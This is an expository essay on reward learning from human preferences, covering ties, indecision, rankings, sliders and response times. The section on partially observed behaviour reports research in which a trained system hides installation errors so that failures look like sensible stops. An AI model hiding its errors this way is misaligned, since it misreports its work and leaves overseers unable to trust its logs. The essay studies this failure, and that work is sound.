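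The opposite mistake is to treat every deviation in a labeller's answers as evidence of what they want. If a labeller clicks at random, a separate reward function is then fitted to their noise and influences what the system does.

### One reward, several, or none

Liu and colleagues see the main statistical challenge as deciding what to estimate: an average reward, one for each group, one for each person, or some robust combination. More data doesn't settle this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly cites work in social choice theory (the study of collective decisions) that treats how to combine preferences as a normative choice.

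A single reward is the right target when labellers want the same thing, such as a correct answer to a factual question. It also takes few resources and benefits from careful labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that well-structured, verified comparisons substantially improved its reward models on every benchmark used. It suggests this may be partly because the benchmarks also consist of carefully selected pairs with a clear winner. If so, the benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a reward model handles questions on which people differ, and the paper expresses doubt that one model can capture such a range of preferences.

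Learning a separate reward for each labeller keeps their differences visible. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a system that learns a few shared reward functions from comparisons that record who made them, then represents each person as a weighted mixture of those functions. Only the weights are personal, and an earlier study she cites inferred them from as few as ten comparisons. To choose between responses, the system uses a jury of these personal reward models to rank them, then combines the rankings in an explicit vote. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting because adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the result.

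The advantage over pooling is that people can inspect the voting rule and argue about it, whereas a pooled fit applies Borda count without anyone having chosen it. The evidence so far is a proof of concept with simulated labellers from different centuries, which showed that the make-up of the jury and the voting rule can each change the outcome substantially.

Grouping people by demographics may miss the differences that matter, though it looks like an easier alternative. Of six demographic traits that Raj tested in PRISM, only gender had a detectable link with how people scored, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their offsets. This is only indirect evidence about what people want, because it concerns how they use a scale.

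Even if we knew exactly what each person prefers, we couldn't tell how much each would gain, because comparisons don't determine the scale of a person's reward. Averaging people's rewards therefore requires an assumption about how their scales compare. Voting avoids this assumption by ignoring how strongly each person prefers an option.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, which no single reward fits. Take three equally large groups:

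| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Every person in this example is perfectly consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, a Bradley-Terry model would have to put A's reward ln 2, or about 0.69, above B's, B's the same amount above C's, and C's the same amount above A's. These three gaps would sum to about 2.08, but the gaps around any cycle must sum to 0. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

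Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse a cycle with the same shares and cite a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of labellers grows. Any such result depends on how varied the labellers' preferences are, since labellers who all agree produce no cycle, however many there are. They also show that a more detailed reward model isn't always better, because it distinguishes between responses that a cruder model treats as the same, which exposes it to more cycles. In their experiments, a model of intermediate detail often fitted best.

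*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward with a preference model, which takes in two responses and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. It treats training as a game between two language models, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its behaviour. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that, without the KL penalty, the resulting model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. In the cycle above, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which mostly generate images.

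This handles cycles, but it doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the earlier case, where 51% of people gain 1 from A and 49% gain 10 from B, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to give A every time, because A beats anything else the model could do. The 49% get nothing, just as they would under a reward fitted to the same error-free comparisons.

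## What do ties, skipped questions and partly observed behaviour tell?

People often see no difference worth reporting between two responses, or can't weigh up the differences they do see, but a labeller with only two buttons still has to pick one. Even a firm answer may be based on only part of the evidence, such as a log of what the system did or two seconds of video. What an algorithm should infer from such feedback depends on why it is incomplete.

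### Room for a tie

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. They assumed that people can't detect very small differences. The labeller perceives the reward gap between A and B with some random error, and calls a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α. With β = 1, this gives

P(A wins) = logistic(gap − α)

P(B wins) = logistic(−gap − α)

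and a tie has the remaining probability. At α = 0 there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry again.

Suppose two equally good responses tie half the time, which requires α = ln 3, or about 1.10. The last two columns show the gap a plain Bradley-Terry fit would give if the developer dropped the ties or assigned each one to A or B at random.

| True gap | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap with ties dropped | Gap with ties split |
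|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 3.98 | 2.54 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the gap because it removes the labellers who were closest to choosing either way, while splitting ties shrinks the gap. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derive the shrinkage for any gap. They show that it has an upper limit, 0.51 for this threshold, but warn that it can still be large relative to the gap. However, much of the distortion is a change of scale. Splitting multiplies the three gaps by similar factors (0.77, 0.81 and 0.85), and a developer who tunes the KL weight λ would correct for most of that change.

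The shrinkage also depends on Liu et al.'s assumption that labellers who see a tie, but have to choose, toss a coin. In Rao and Kupper's account, these labellers still perceive a slight difference and could go by it. Forced choices would then favour A 73% of the time at a gap of 1, as Bradley-Terry predicts, and there would be no shrinkage.

Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970:

P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 2ν × √(exp(r(A)) × exp(r(B)))]

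The last term in the denominator accounts for ties, and ν sets how common they are. At ν = 1, equal responses again tie half the time. In this model the odds of A winning rather than B are always exp(gap), so dropping the ties doesn't bias the estimated gap.

Even then, dropping ties discards information, because nothing else in the data keeps the two rewards close when people can't choose between the options. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports tie rates on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The median rate was 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of chatbots and 21.1% across closely matched ones.

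Some ties reflect the question more than the chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties on the same site were about a third more likely on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones. So a tie doesn't necessarily mean that two chatbots are equally capable. This matters less for a reward model, which compares responses to a single prompt, because two correct answers to an easy question should get similar rewards.

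### Training language models on ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas. For translation, a language model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored their closeness to a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tie. For summaries of Reddit posts, the tie for each prompt was the pair that an earlier DPO model separated least.

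Plain DPO can't represent a tie, so it received each tied pair as a win for one side. Adding these pairs made its translations and summaries worse. Adding them did no harm with either tie formula. Models trained with these formulas performed about as well as plain DPO trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

The effect on the learned rewards was much larger. These are the reward gaps on new translation pairs, at the lowest KL weight tested:

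| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Standard deviation of the gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The model trained with plain DPO had strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality, sometimes one way and sometimes the other. The tie formulas mostly removed these preferences but made some other results worse. With Rao-Kupper, the model correctly identified 72% of the ties instead of 33%, but 75% of the clear pairs instead of 87%.

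No person labelled any of these pairs as ties. Liu and colleagues didn't use human labels for ties either. They had language models label them, and found that a model with ties clearly outperformed one without. *TODO* (2024) also reports that a tie-aware version of DPO consistently beat the original. Model-labelled ties may differ a lot from human ones. GPT-4.1, used as a judge in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), labelled only 4.25% of single-turn questions as ties and often missed the ties that people had reported.

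### Equal or undecided?

A labeller may be unable to choose between two responses to a patient's question about a diagnosis, one accurate but harsh and the other kind but vague. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to either, such as correcting a typo, would make the labeller prefer it. It probably wouldn't here, so the labeller's indecision doesn't mean that the rewards are equal.

Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish conflict from indifference in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. A person is indifferent when deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but in conflict when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers. A tie model would treat both states as evidence of a small reward gap.

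*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for each of several reasons people may not choose: the difference between the options is small, both are bad, both are very good, or neither is better in every respect. If two responses are worth −10 and −4, for example, a labeller may refuse to endorse either because both are bad, even though the gap is large.

They also asked two groups of people the same 15 survey questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 62 people in one group could answer "flip a coin", while the 60 in the other had to pick a patient.

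| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share for the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Free to flip, flips dropped | 88.7% |
| Free to flip, each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77.3% |
| Forced to choose | 83.4% |

Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduced the forced answers, and the differences were statistically significant. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who flipped a coin would have picked the majority's patient when forced to choose. This is a problem for methods that treat forced ties as random.

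McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are indecisive for reasons other than the options being nearly equal. That may well be true, but this test doesn't establish it, because Rao and Kupper's labellers would produce the same pattern. They perceive a small difference and follow it when forced to choose, so the forced share would again fall between the other two.

More response buttons could separate some of these cases. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision in ways that didn't match the learning algorithm's assumptions, for example by always favouring one option or deciding on a single feature. This reduced accuracy greatly on some measures and only modestly on others. When the simulated people could report indecision, the algorithm needed considerably fewer questions, even when one button covered both conflict and indifference.

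The wording of the answer options matters, though. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), labellers could answer A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". This keeps ties separate, but the last option mixes labellers who judged both rewards to be low with those who made no judgement.

### When people skip the question

People skip hard questions more often than easy ones. In *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026), ten people sorted 2,999 consumer complaints into categories. They answered 97.2% of the time on the clearest 10% of complaints, as ranked by a classifier, and 82.7% of the time on the least clear 10%. People probably also skip hard comparisons more often, since *CLARIFY* (2025) found that they struggle to tell apart clips with similar rewards.

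Skipping hard pairs doesn't by itself bias the remaining answers. If people skip a given pair with the same probability whichever option they prefer, the answers still favour each option in the right proportion, though there are fewer of them. The danger is that the reward model then has to extrapolate from easy pairs to hard ones. Lee and colleagues' simulated labeller, who skips when both clips are bad, leaves this kind of gap in the data, as does a similar rule in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026).

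Skipped questions bias the data when skipping depends on the answer the person would have given. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer a blunt response and 40 prefer a polite one, but half of those who prefer the blunt one skip the question because they are embarrassed to say so. The data then contain 30 votes for blunt and 40 for polite. A Bradley-Terry fit would put the polite response ahead by 0.29, when the blunt one is actually ahead by 0.41.

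Collecting more answers of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. Counting the skips at least shows the uncertainty. With 30 votes for blunt, 40 for polite and 30 skips, the share who prefer blunt could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, so the data don't determine which response is better.

### Judging by what seems to have happened

A labeller can also answer every question confidently and be wrong about what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse labellers who see only part of a trajectory. Such a labeller considers what might have happened, weighs each possibility by how likely it seems, and compares the averages:

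P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × [believed reward of A − believed reward of B])

where the believed reward is the average over all trajectories that the labeller thinks could have produced what they saw. Standard preference learning treats these answers as judgements of the trajectories themselves. It therefore learns how good each trajectory looks.

In the paper's main example, an AI system installs software and the labeller reads the log. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1. The system can stop there or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the graphics processor, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The system can also suppress the error messages, and a hidden failure is worth 1 less than a visible one.

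If only the drivers appear in the log, either the system stopped after installing them, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA and hid the failure, for a total of −5. A labeller who considers these equally likely values that log at −2. One who is 90% sure of a hidden failure values it at −4.4. The table shows the average value of each course of action in two situations.

| Course of action | True value, success 50% likely | How it looks, suspicion 50% | True value, success 10% likely | How it looks, suspicion 90% |
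|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is 50% likely, the best course is to attempt the task and log any errors, but training favours hiding them because a hidden failure can look like a sensible decision to stop. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their definition requires only that labellers overestimate the system more than they would under the best behaviour, and that the system looks better as a result, so no intention to deceive is needed.

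Labellers could remove the incentive to hide errors by being more suspicious, in this case more than 83% sure that a bare log conceals a failure. But suspicion creates a different problem when success is only 10% likely. The system should then stop after the drivers, but a suspicious labeller would take the bare log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the log will show the failure openly. This is overjustification, in which the system gives up real reward to avoid looking worse than it is. In another example, the system prints a long log to prove that an installation worked, although the labeller would rather not read it.

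Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong if each trajectory always produces the same view. If the behaviour that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the first must show one or both of these problems compared with the second. The result also covers DPO, because DPO learns from the same answers.

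### Recovering the reward from beliefs

If the developer knows what labellers believe, they may still be able to recover the true reward. Unlimited comparisons reveal the believed reward of every possible log, up to a constant added to all of them. Each believed reward is an average of true rewards weighted by the labeller's beliefs, so each log provides one equation for the true rewards.

The equations determine the true total reward of every trajectory, again up to a constant, if and only if every assignment of rewards to steps that gives every log a believed total of zero also gives every trajectory a true total of zero. If an assignment fails this condition, adding it to the true reward would change some trajectory's true total without changing any labeller's answer.

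The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so only the average of the totals for the two cases can be inferred from the labellers' answers. If labellers consider the cases equally likely, totals of 11 for both fit the answers as well as 1 for showing errors and 21 for suppressing them. A system trained on the second pair of totals would suppress errors even though the developer's model of the labeller was perfect.

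The example with the long log passes even though a quiet success and an early stop produce the same log. This is because a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, and other logs contain enough of the same steps to tell the two apart.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated labellers in four versions of these examples. Standard learning chose the wrong behaviour every time. Learning with the labellers' true beliefs chose the right one in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of these to luck because the equations did not determine the answer. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward if the equations have a single solution.

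It is hard in practice to find out what labellers believe. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. Other options are to pay for some labels from people who see everything, or to let labellers ask the system what it did, which helps only if its answers are reliable.

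### What does a labeller judge in a short clip?

In robotics and games, the missing part is usually what comes before and after the clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers add up the reward inside it. With β = 1, this partial-return model is

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall regret:

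P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

regret = Σ [V\*(state) − Q\*(state, action)]

Here V\* is the expected total reward from a state onward under perfect play, and Q\* is the same total if the next action is the one in the clip. The sum is over the steps of the clip. If each action has only one possible outcome, the sum simplifies to V\*(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(last state)].

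Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start five steps away. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in clip 1 and two steps away from it in clip 2. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that labellers will be split evenly. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for clip 1 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for clip 2, so the regret model predicts that 98% of labellers will prefer clip 1, which seems much more likely.

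The models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so the dispute matters mainly for robots, games and unfinished tasks.

### What each model can identify

Knox and colleagues asked which kind of answer would be more informative if people gave it perfectly. They compared clips of equal length and called a model identifiable if unlimited answers determine which behaviour is best. The regret model is always identifiable, whether or not the labellers make random errors. An optimal clip has a regret of exactly 0 and every other clip has more, so the clips that no other clip beats show which actions are optimal in each state.

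The partial-return model can fail in several ways:

- If labellers never err, their answers give only the order of the outcomes, so they can't show whether a gamble is worth taking.
- If a task can end early, adding a constant to every step changes the best behaviour but not the answers. Changing the robot's −1 per step to +1 would teach it to avoid the goal for ever.
- If clips contain only one step, the answers can't show how much the labeller discounts later rewards.

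Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result doesn't contradict this, because it assumed random errors of a known form and fragments of different lengths.

### The test with people

Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares to find out which model describes people better. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The volunteers then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. They counted "same" as half a vote for each clip and excluded "can't tell".

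| Model | Average loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column shows the loss as a probability, exp(−loss). The regret model does better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The "same" answers are part of the reason, because each counts as half a vote for each option, and no model can do better than a coin toss on those.

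With 18 to 90 of these answers, the rewards learned by the regret model produced near-optimal play more often than those learned by the partial return model. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal play, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it, and without those pairs it did worse than random play.

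However, the regret model assumes that labellers can recognise the best behaviour. This is much more plausible for the volunteers, who had just learned the rules, the rewards and how to play, than for someone watching an unfamiliar robot.

### Replies to the regret model

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward inside the clip plus their own estimate of the reward that will follow. When that estimate is always zero, bootstrapped return is the same as partial return, so a system that assumes bootstrapped return can also learn from people who only add up the rewards in the clip. A system that assumes people judge by regret may learn the wrong thing from them. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives 0 and leads to a reward of 10. A labeller who counts only the reward in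 a one-step clip prefers the first action, and a system that treats this preference as showing which action is better will learn to give up the 10.

*SP3O* (2026) also proposes a model between the two. It objects that regret requires labellers to know or estimate how each action compares with the best one. Its own model includes the value of what follows a clip, which it argues requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

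Developers could also try to change the labellers instead of the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that lead people to judge clips the way the algorithm assumes. It notes that partial return is still attractive because it makes rewards simpler to learn. Training labellers this way is reasonable as long as it changes how they express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

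Showing longer clips doesn't solve every problem of this kind, because some preferences concern how a system behaves across many cases. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants a decision rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whether the rule should spare one person over another then depends on whom it spares elsewhere, which no single comparison shows. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual cases can't reveal the strongest preferences of this type at all, even to a developer who suspects they exist.

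## What do rankings, strength of preference and response time add to a comparison?

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, even when the labeller has seen everything that matters. Developers can get more information from a labeller by showing several options at once, asking how much better the preferred one is, or recording how long the answer took. Each method adds an assumption about how people answer, and most of the gains were measured with simulated labellers that fit that assumption exactly.

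### Ranking more than two options

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick follows the exponential choice formula from earlier, applied to the options still available.

Suppose β = 1 and responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the correct order is the product of two picks:

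1. A comes first with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67.
2. B then beats C with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73.

The product is 0.49, so about half of all labellers would make at least one mistake. The most likely wrong order is B, A, C, at 22%, and the complete reversal has a probability of 2.4%.

A developer can use this formula to fit the rewards to whole rankings. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead split each ranking into pairs and fitted the rewards to those. They stopped the overfitting described earlier by putting all the pairs from one prompt in a single training example, which also meant that the network had to score each response only once.

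Splitting a ranking into pairs and treating them as independent misstates the ranking's probability. For the three pairs above, it would give the correct order a probability of 47% and assign 13% to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. The method still finds the right rewards because each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry in the Plackett-Luce model. For example, A ranks above B 73% of the time whether or not C is in the ranking.

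*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge on the true reward if that reward is a weighted sum of known features. With enough data, fitting whole rankings gives the smaller error. Simulations with up to 500 rankings of four or nine options confirmed this, and the advantage was larger with nine.

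Their formulas don't directly show how many comparisons a ranking replaces, but this is easy to work out when all the options are equally good:

| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in separate comparisons, fitted whole | Worth in separate comparisons, cut into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine responses therefore gives far less information than 36 separate comparisons, but it is still efficient, because twelve separate comparisons would require reading 24 responses instead of nine. The fitting method matters much less than the decision to collect rankings.

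These savings depend on people ranking nine responses as carefully as they compare two. Zhu and colleagues consider only small sets for this reason, and cite a recommendation to ask about no more than seven options, fewer than the nine that InstructGPT's labellers sometimes ranked.

### When a third option changes the odds

The Plackett-Luce model builds on the exponential formula, so it also assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. This assumption fails when some options are near-copies, as with the near-identical routes around a table.

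Suppose half the labellers always want a long response and the other half always want a short one, so the two responses tie. The developer then adds a reworded copy of the short response that everyone considers equally good. The long response is still the favourite of 50% of labellers, but the two short ones now get 25% each, so the odds of long against the original short response go from 1:1 to 2:1.

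The reward a developer infers from these people depends on the method:

| Data used | Reward of the long response, relative to each short one |
|---|---|
| First choices only | 0.69 higher |
| Whole rankings | 0.25 lower |
| All pairs cut from the rankings | Equal |

Adding a copy of the short response makes the long response look better if the model uses only first choices, because the two short responses split their votes. If the model uses whole rankings, the copy makes the long response look worse, because everyone who ranks it below one short response also ranks it below the other, and the model counts this as extra evidence. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives the same result as before the copy was added.

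Splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT does, is less precise than fitting them whole if the Plackett-Luce model is right, but safer if it is wrong. It may be wrong for responses that one language model writes to one prompt, because they are often near-copies of each other. Fitting whole rankings of four options improves precision by only a few per cent, so InstructGPT's method seems the better default to me, despite the theorem.

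### Moving a slider

A ranking shows the order of the options but gives only indirect evidence about the gaps. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, asked for the gap directly. Their labellers compared two robot trajectories by moving a slider between −1 (strongly prefer one) and 1 (strongly prefer the other). Apart from random error, the model is

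slider position = reward gap / (s × D)

with anything beyond −1 or 1 cut off at the end of the slider. D is the largest reward gap between any two trajectories for that person. The saturation point s, between 0 and 1, is the share of D at which the person pushes the slider all the way.

An error-free choice shows only that the gap is positive. An error-free slider position of 0.5 shows that the gap is exactly half of s × D, which rules out many more reward functions. But people with very different gaps can give the same answer:

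| Labeller | Largest gap D | Saturation point s | Gap for this pair | Slider position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot, uses the whole slider | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cares a lot, reaches the end early | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Cares little, uses the whole slider | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Much better" means the same to two labellers only if s × D is the same for both. Labellers who use the slider in the same way must therefore also have the same amount at stake. Their answers can't confirm this, because doubling all of a person's rewards also doubles D and leaves every slider position unchanged. Slider answers can show that a person's preference is twice as strong for one pair as for another, but not that one person cares twice as much as another.

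Wilde and colleagues avoided most of this problem by learning a separate reward function for each person and estimating s along with it. They compared the slider with a choice between one trajectory, the other, and "about equal". In a driving simulation with 284 simulated users, they measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. After 20 questions, the slider scored 0.86 and the three-way choice 0.77 when the algorithm picked the most informative questions. When it picked questions at random, the scores were 0.75 and 0.64. The reward of the resulting behaviour had less room to improve, and the slider raised it from 97% to 100% of the maximum with informative questions and from 94% to 97% with random ones.

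They then ran two studies, in which 18 and 14 people taught a robot arm to serve a drink. After ten questions, the model trained on slider data predicted people's later answers significantly better. However, those answers were also slider positions, which may favour that model. People's ratings of the trajectory the robot learned did not differ significantly between the methods. Participants also found the slider slightly harder to use, and no more expressive.

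All the methods got the same number of questions, so these results show better learning per question in simulation but don't show how many labels were saved. Real answers were also much noisier than the simulated ones. The researchers set the standard deviation of the error to 0.1 in the simulation and, after pilot trials, to 0.35 for people, which is more than a third of the distance from the slider's middle to its end.

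### "Slightly better" as a probability

Language-model developers more often have labellers describe strength of preference in words. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's labellers for the Llama 3 models marked the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest, losing most of the information about strength of preference.

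Liu and colleagues turn each label into a number z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". If m is the reward model's probability that the first response is better, the loss is

−z × log m − (1 − z) × log(1 − m)

When z = 0.75, this is the conservative loss described earlier with a flip rate of 25%. These soft labels limit the gap only where the labeller reported a weak preference, while the conservative loss limits it on every comparison.

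The method assumes that the labels for a pair average to the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80% and labellers can say "better", "same" or "worse" (scored 1, 0.5 and 0), the assumption holds if 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. One such answer has a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a plain choice, so it would be as precise as the average of about 2.7 plain choices.

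We have no reason to expect this of people who report their own feelings. Suppose 60% of labellers slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If they label honestly, their labels are 0.75 and 0, which average 0.45. The fit therefore puts B ahead by 0.20, although A wins 60% of comparisons. This may be the better outcome, since it accounts for how strongly people feel. But it depends on "slightly" meaning the same to both groups, which is the same problem that sliders have.

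Liu and colleagues propose telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives everyone the same scale, but it requires labellers to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own preferences, and they may be bad at it.

The researchers took the true probabilities from a large reward model and generated labels that satisfied the assumption by design, so the experiment tested the loss but not whether human labellers satisfy the assumption. They trained two small reward models, with one and two billion parameters. The table gives the models' accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate set of test pairs.

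| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels made almost no difference on the same dataset but improved results on RewardBench by three to four points. Most of that gain came from adding a middle option for ties. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma, so labeling the strength of a preference contributed little beyond allowing ties. The experiment held the number of labels fixed, so it doesn't measure how many labels a finer scale would save.

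### Margins

A margin loss uses the strength label in another way. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward gap before applying the Bradley-Terry formula:

−log logistic(gap − margin)

The developer might set the margin to 0 for "slightly better" and 1 for "much better". With a margin of 1, the gap between the two responses' rewards has to be 1 point larger to reach the same loss, so training pushes the rewards further apart when the preference is strong.

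Soft labels limit the reward gap when a preference is weak, while margins widen it when a preference is strong. Margins make the gap harder to interpret because the formula no longer gives the probability of the labeller's choice. If 73% of labellers choose A and everyone marks the difference as "much better", the fitted gap is about 1.65 instead of 1. Whether the larger gap is an improvement depends on whether the developer picked the right margin, and comparisons provide no unit for measuring it. Asking one person which of two preferences is stronger avoids the need for a shared scale.

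### What the time of an answer shows

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. Response times could therefore provide evidence of how strong a preference is without an extra question.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. While a person thinks, evidence for A or B builds up in small random steps, with a steady drift towards the better option. The drift equals the reward gap. When the evidence for either option reaches a threshold a, the person picks that option. This gives

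P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × gap))

average decision time = (a / gap) × tanh(a × gap)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. At a gap of zero the average time is a². The first formula is Bradley-Terry with β = 2a, so a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence, is slower but more consistent.

With a = 1, in arbitrary units of time:

| Reward gap | Picks the better option | Average decision time | Answers needed without times, relative to with times |
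|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Choices barely change between gaps of 2 and 3, so it takes a great many choices to tell the two gaps apart. The average response time, however, falls by almost a third. The last column shows the theoretical saving for one pair that people judge many times, if the model is right and the developer knows a.

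Dividing the two averages gives a simple way to estimate the gap. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1:

gap / a = average choice / average decision time

At a gap of 2, the average choice is 0.964, and 0.964 / 0.482 = 2.

Times also bear on a problem that no number of comparisons can solve. Earlier, three combinations of β and the reward gap all predicted that 73% of labellers would choose A. Their predicted decision times are very different:

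| Rationality coefficient β | Reward gap | Chooses A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 73% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |

Careless people with strong preferences answer fast and careful people with weak preferences answer slowly, but response times distinguish them only if everyone's evidence is equally noisy per second. The model assumes this by convention, so response times can't conclusively show how much one person cares compared with another.

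### Tests of response time

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio to find a person's favourite among many options within a limited total time. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person in three published datasets, in which 42, 31 and 39 people had chosen between foods, and used the fitted models to simulate new choices and response times.

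The method that used response times as well as choices consistently made fewer mistakes than the one that used choices alone. The advantage came from easy questions. Response times added little on close questions, but did no harm. A developer who doesn't have response times can concentrate on close questions instead, but people take longer to answer those, and this strategy did worst in the food simulations.

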